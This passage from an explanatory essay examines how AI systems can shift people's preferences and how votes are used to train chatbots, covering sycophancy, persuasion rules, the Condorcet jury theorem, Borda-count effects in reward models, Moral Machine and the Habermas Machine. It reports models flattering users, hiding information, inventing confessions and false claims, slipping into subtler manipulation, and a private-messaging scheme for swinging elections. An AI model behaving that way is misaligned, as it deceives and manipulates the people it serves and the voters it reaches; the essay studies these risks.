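| The person's at the start | The AI may lock in old views, or make someone like Derek miserable |
| Those the person would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help people to improve their preferences, and may still influence them badly |
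| The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still push people away from it |
| Every set the person could come to have, with none worse off than without the AI | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

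They argue that ordinary training on human approval is most like the second row, because people judge a response after reading it. The model can therefore win approval by flattering them or hiding information, which is consistent with the sycophancy OpenAI found in GPT-4o.

The problem is milder when a campaign changes only people's factual beliefs. Suppose Carla opposes the tax because she thinks it will cost her $600 a year, and the model shows her that it will cost $60. The old Carla would presumably have wanted to know this, so the conversation did her good by both her old and her new preferences. If the model instead gets her to care more about libraries and less about her own budget, whether the conversation did her good may depend on which preferences are used to judge it.

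The campaign could ask people beforehand what kinds of influence they would accept. Carla might accept an AI changing her mind with accurate figures but not with flattery. Carroll and colleagues' model doesn't represent such wishes directly, though they suggest that future versions might. Asking beforehand has the advantage that the AI hasn't yet influenced people's answers, although they may not foresee every technique it could use.

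### Are rules against lying and pressure enough?

Despite these results, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. People often help others whose preferences are changing, and usually do so acceptably without a theory of which preferences count. A campaign could take the same attitude, forbidding its model to lie or to pressure voters while accepting that no objective will be perfect.

Such rules would prohibit much of the worst behaviour in the training experiments, including the invented confessions and false claims about bookings. But pressure is harder to define than lying. Wei and colleagues include "I urge you to update your belief" among their examples of coercive language, yet many candidates say stronger things to a crowd, so a rule that strict would forbid a good deal of ordinary campaigning.

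Some troubling cases would pass both rules. The message that leaves out the doubling of the tax contains no lie. Alice's assistant could have calmed her without deceiving or pressing her, and McKenna's flood of honest arguments would also pass. The campaign could also require the model to mention important drawbacks and reveal its purpose. Those requirements would address the tax message and hidden aims, but not Alice's case or the flood of arguments.

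Human campaigners also choose their facts and try to change what voters care about. Democracies tolerate this partly because opponents and journalists can supply what the campaigners leave out. A few rules of conduct may therefore be enough for a short exchange about a ballot measure that has an active No campaign. They are less adequate for a companion or assistant that talks to someone every day. No opponent takes part in those conversations, and El-Sayed and colleagues warn that an AI can persuade people over a long period in steps too small to notice.

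A model trained on belief shifts is also more likely than most people to exploit weaknesses in the rules. A human campaigner may avoid a misleading message out of conscience or fear of embarrassment, even if the rules allow it. The model is rewarded for shifting beliefs whether its message is scrupulous or barely complies, and it may switch to subtler manipulation, as some of Williams and colleagues' models did. A campaign that relied on rules would have to keep reading its model's conversations and rewriting the rules throughout training.

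## Whether a vote can show which answer is right

A campaign that trains a model to win votes rewards it for moving Carla from No to Yes, whether or not the library tax is a good idea. Developers can also use votes to find out what a model should say. For example, the city might build a chatbot that answers questions about the tax, have residents vote on rival answers, and train the chatbot to give the winning ones. This makes sense only if the votes are evidence of which answer is right, or if an answer is right because residents chose it.

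Whether a vote can show which answer is right may depend on the question. "Will the Eastside branch close without the tax?" has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. People disagree about whether "Should the city keep the branch open?" has such an answer.

### Votes as evidence

Suppose 101 residents vote on whether the branch will close. Each has the same chance p of being right, and one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Then

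chance of a correct majority = sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k)

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. If p is 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time, although each resident is barely better than a coin.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
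|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

This is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Siscoe (2022), in *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy*, explains that some philosophers use it to argue for democratic government. But the last column follows from the same mathematics as the middle one. If most residents share a misconception about the library's budget, a bigger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and a chatbot trained on the winning answers will learn the misconception.

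The developer therefore needs to know whether p is above one half. For forecasts, the city could test residents on past questions whose answers are now known, though skill at those may not carry over to new questions.

The winning margin matters too. If each voter independently has probability p of being right, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are (p / (1 − p)) raised to the power of its lead in votes. With p at 0.55, the winning answer has only a 55% chance of being right after a 51–50 vote, but about a 98% chance after a 60–41 vote. A developer who uses votes as evidence should therefore barely update the model after a 51–50 vote.

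### One message to every voter

The assumption that voters make independent mistakes is hard to satisfy. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but people who read the same newspaper may still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared ways of thinking and a noisy room as common causes that lead people to be right or wrong together.

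A persuasive message sent to everyone has the same effect. Suppose the Yes campaign tells all 101 residents what will happen to the branch. Its message is accurate three times out of four, and each resident then has a 60% chance of being right. When the message is misleading, that chance falls to 40%. Each resident is still right 55% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 74% of the time instead of 84%. Even with a million voters, the majority would be right only 75% of the time, because most of them would be wrong whenever the message was misleading.

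A message sent to every voter can also improve the vote. If it were accurate 95% of the time, the majority of 101 voters would be right about 93% of the time, which is better than with no message. A developer has to worry about how often the message is wrong, because the voters no longer correct its mistakes.

Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, present a model in which, by contrast, a public message makes no difference to the result of a very large election. Voters in the model choose between two policies, and most of them would prefer one if a certain fact were true and the other if it were false. Each voter has a little private information about the fact and knows how reliable the campaign's messages are. Voters take that reliability into account when they interpret a public message, so their private information still decides the outcome.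 The residents in the example above were misled because they did not do this.

Heese and Lauermann show that someone who knows the truth can get the wrong policy elected by sending voters private messages that are nearly always true. The sender tells every voter the truth except on rare occasions, when the sender gives nearly everyone a message with no information and a few people a false one. Voters know this plan, but not which of the two cases they are in.

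Each voter then reasons that her vote matters only if the others are tied. A tie is much more likely when most people have learned nothing. So if her vote matters, she is probably one of the few with a false message, and she should vote against what it says. But everyone has nearly always received the truth, so nearly every uncommitted voter votes the wrong way.

The result shows only that this can happen, and Heese and Lauermann also prove that the same messages are compatible with a stable pattern of voting in which the right policy wins. People may not reason about ties, either because it is too complicated or because they just want to vote for what they believe. In Heese and Lauermann's numerical examples, the trick still works when a large share of voters simply vote for what they believe. An AI texting system could send private messages of this kind, but the trick depends on how voters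 interpret one another's information and wouldn't require persuasive writing.

### Votes as decisions

If the library tax passes by 52% to 48%, the voters have decided to have a tax. Few people would say that they have discovered something. On this view, there was no right answer before the vote, so the result can't be wrong.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) applies this distinction to annotators, the people whose judgements developers use to train chatbots. Their judgements can matter as evidence, because of what they say and how well it reflects some independent standard, or as exercises of authority, because of who the annotators are. A developer who asks annotators only which answer they prefer may not be asking for evidence of anything, and may instead be letting them make a decision.

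One objection is that annotators have no independent authority, because developers design the task and annotators answer to them. This seems right for someone paid to apply a company's rulebook, but less convincing for city residents who vote on how their own city's chatbot should behave.

A model trained on decisions can still accurately predict how residents will vote and, afterwards, correctly report that they voted to keep the branch open. But on this view, their vote doesn't measure whether the branch ought to stay open, so the model can't learn that from it.

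Treating votes as evidence leads to different training choices than treating them as decisions. If votes are evidence, the city could replace 10,000 residents with 50 librarians who are right more often. But if votes are decisions, leaving out the residents wrongs them even if the librarians would have chosen the same answer. A 51–50 result is a valid decision even though it is almost no evidence of which answer is right. A false message makes the votes worse evidence and also makes the decision less clearly the residents' own, which is one reason to ask whether they would endorse it on reflection.

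Many real votes mix judgments about the public good with personal preferences. *Jury Theorems* gives the example of a presidential election, where it is unclear whether the question is who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Elin might vote for the tax because she thinks it is good for the city, while Ben votes for it because he uses the library. Adding up their votes can still make sense, because if the right policy is whichever benefits most people, a majority can find it even when each person considers only their own interests.

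### What a model could learn from moral votes

Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts independent of opinion, would say that a model could predict every moral vote perfectly and still be wrong about morality, since majorities in many past societies accepted slavery. They could still treat votes as evidence if people were right more often than not. But there is no agreed set of correct moral answers to test this against, and people who grow up in the same culture are likely to share moral mistakes. A realist therefore has no easy way to tell whether the majority in a given set of moral votes is more likely to be right or wrong.

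Some opponents of realism think that moral judgements express attitudes, much as judgements of taste may express desires. On this view, the model has learned what people approve of, and there is nothing further for it to be right or wrong about. Others, the constructivists, think that moral facts exist but that people create them, for example through their agreements. *Jury Theorems* points out that Condorcet's mathematics applies to such facts too, as long as they exist before the vote. If a city has long accepted that every neighbourhood should have a library, a hurried vote to close one could be mistaken by the city's own standard.

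The dispute matters in practice when opinion changes. Suppose 60% of residents think the rich should pay more for libraries, and ten years later only 40% do. If nothing relevant has changed, a realist has to say that one of the majorities was wrong, and would want to know whether new arguments or a persuasion campaign had moved people. Someone who thinks the model should only reflect current attitudes could simply retrain it. Accuracy on new votes can't settle the dispute, because both sides already accept that the model can predict votes.

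### How the counting rule picks the winner

People who agree about what a vote means still have to decide how to count it. Suppose five residents rank three possible answers from the city's chatbot. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

A beats B by three votes to two, and beats C by the same margin, so A wins by majority. The Borda count instead gives two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third. A gets 6 points from its three first places, B gets 7 from two first places and three second places, and C gets 2, so B wins although most residents prefer A. If C had not been on the list, A would have won under either rule.

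Chatbot developers rarely choose a voting rule deliberately, but *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the usual method of training a reward model ranks answers by one such rule, Borda count. The method uses the same formula as AdLlama's reward model to predict, from two answers' scores, what share of people will prefer each one.

Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted shares against all its rivals add up to the same total as its actual shares. In the example, 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, so A's total is 1.2. B's total is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and C's is 0.4. An answer with a higher total must get a higher score, so B comes first. Multiplying these totals by five, the number of voters, gives the Borda points 6, 7 and 2.

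The fitted model would predict that about 58% of residents prefer B to A, even though 60% prefer A to B. More data wouldn't correct this, because a single score for each answer can't reproduce all three comparisons.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and pairs of answers drawn at random with equal frequency. Real training data don't fully meet these assumptions. If the developer showed residents only A and B, A would win, so the choice of answers to compare can decide the result.

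Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one point of usefulness from hearing about the grant and the other 20% gain 20 points, mentioning it raises average usefulness by 3.2 points. But the answer without the grant wins 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot not to mention it. Doubling the benefit to poorer students wouldn't change any of the comparisons. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

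People can exploit the Borda count by lying about their preferences. If the three residents who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, A keeps its 6 points, C rises to 5 and B drops to 4, so A now wins. An annotator who understood the training method would have the same incentive to lie. The developer might then be training on dishonest votes, whether it treats them as evidence of which answer is right or as a decision between answers. The public votes that rank chatbots have a similar weakness, since visitors needn't vote for the answer they think is better.

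Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that the range can reveal disagreement. They tested this on data in which half the comparisons rewarded helpful answers and half rewarded harmless ones, with no labels showing which were which. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Ranking answers by a score near the bottom of their predicted range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

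The gain came from the caution, since without it the new reward models preferred harmful answers slightly more often than the ordinary one did. Such caution is sensible when the disagreement is about safety, but in a vote about libraries it would let a small group that hated an answer nearly veto it. The method can detect a disagreement, but somebody still has to decide how to handle it.

### The Moral Machine

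The largest attempt to build a system that makes moral decisions from people's votes began with a website called Moral Machine. Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill, such as its passengers or pedestrians crossing on a red light. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices by 1,303,778 people.

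Noothigattu and colleagues described each outcome by 23 features, including how many people would die, whether they were crossing legally, and how many of them were children, doctors or athletes. They estimated a weight for every feature for each voter, to model how that person would judge any dilemma. They then averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights into one. A car facing a new dilemma would add up the weighted features of each option and choose the one with the best total. They intended this method only for cases in which the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not determine what it should do.

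The averaged model chose the same option as a Borda count of the individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options, and in 95.1% of those with ten. This shows that averaging loses little information compared with polling all the models. It doesn't show that the models match the people, let alone that the choices are right. Noothigattu and colleagues say they couldn't check the results against the voters themselves, because nobody knows what all 1.3 million would have chosen in a new dilemma.

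The individual models may be poor because the researchers had to estimate 23 weights from about 14 choices per voter. In their simulations with 20 features, even 30 choices per voter led to the right winner only 74.6% of the time. They expect much of this error to cancel out across voters, and they report later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters resemble one another.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, in their averaged model, the same option wins under common voting rules such as the Borda count and choosing the option with the most first-place votes. This is consistent with the example of the five residents because the averaged model gives each option one typical score and treats disagreement as random variation around it, so it can't represent two camps with opposite rankings. The researchers suggest keeping several summary models instead of one, but that would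 again require choosing how to combine them.

The title of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) refers to the worry that averaging votes can let the majority win every time. Suppose 60% of voters give a weight of +1 to sparing passengers and 40% give it −1. The average is +0.2, so the car spares the passengers in every dilemma decided by this feature, and the 40% never get their way. Designers who treat votes as decisions might want to let the minority win sometimes, but those who treat votes as evidence of the right answer might not, if they think the minority is mistaken.

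The proposal draws on both views. It presents the result as society's choice, but it also cites the hope that averaging will cancel out individuals' moral mistakes, which makes sense only if moral judgments can be wrong. Averaging would also cancel out only the mistakes that voters don't share. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that the website was originally meant to describe people's preferences, and asks how anyone could know that the system's choices are moral. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether a car should consider gender or profession in deciding who lives, and if it shouldn't, collecting more votes on the matter won't help.

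Their approach looks more reasonable in a later project that allocated donated food in Pittsburgh. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff of the charity 412 Food Rescue. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The voters knew the work and had some claim to decide how it was done, so their votes are fairly good on either view. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) builds on the original proposal and mentions kidney exchanges and help for judges as other possible uses.

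### The Habermas Machine

People who choose between two fixed options can't explain themselves or find a compromise. The Habermas Machine, an AI system that Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, instead drafts statements for people to endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024), small groups of British participants wrote their opinions on a question about a topic such as Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage or childcare. The AI drafted statements meant to express the group's common ground, the participants criticised them, and the AI revised them.

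Tessler and colleagues trained a reward model on ratings collected from participants over several rounds, aiming to maximise the group's approval. Tessler stressed that the system "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator", according to *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"* (2024).

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups became less divided after the AI's mediation, but groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not. Tessler and colleagues also report that the statements featured dissenters' views prominently instead of reflecting only the majority's.

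Training on votes as decisions suits this case about as well as any. A statement of what a group agrees on is right largely because the group accepts it. Its members can say whether they accept it, so the statement can be judged without election returns or hidden moral facts.

The counting rule still matters. Suppose five people rate two statements from 1 to 7. One statement gets four 7s and a 1, and the other gets five 5s. The first has the higher average, 5.8 against 5, but one person gave it the lowest possible rating. A developer who wants common ground might prefer the second, and the ratings alone don't show which is better.

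A model that maximises approval might also learn to be vague. Everyone in the library debate could endorse a statement that libraries are valuable and that taxes should be fair. The high ratings for clarity and informativeness suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in the study, but people might also have given those ratings because they found a statement pleasant.

Tessler's distinction between mediating and persuading is valid because nobody chose in advance which side the AI should favour. But people did change their views after reading what it wrote, and it is unclear whether this makes the group's opinion better evidence. According to *Jury Theorems*, discussion makes people's judgements less independent but usually makes each person better informed. If thousands of groups used the same AI mediator, any slant in its statements would reach all of them, much as the campaign's message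 reached all 101 residents.

Others have questioned what the study measured. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the findings are statistically sound, but argues that AI should support the human relationships that are part of democratic debate. A group might get a better statement from the machine but lose something by not working it out together. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that there has been much speculation about such systems but relatively little research testing how well they work.

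Agreement within a group also can't reveal a mistake that its members share. If five residents all wrongly believe that the library tax costs $600 a year, the AI could include that figure in their common statement and all five would endorse it. The city could reduce this risk by checking the statement against the tax schedule before asking anyone to rate it. It would then use the schedule to establish what the tax costs and the residents' votes to judge whether the library is worth it.
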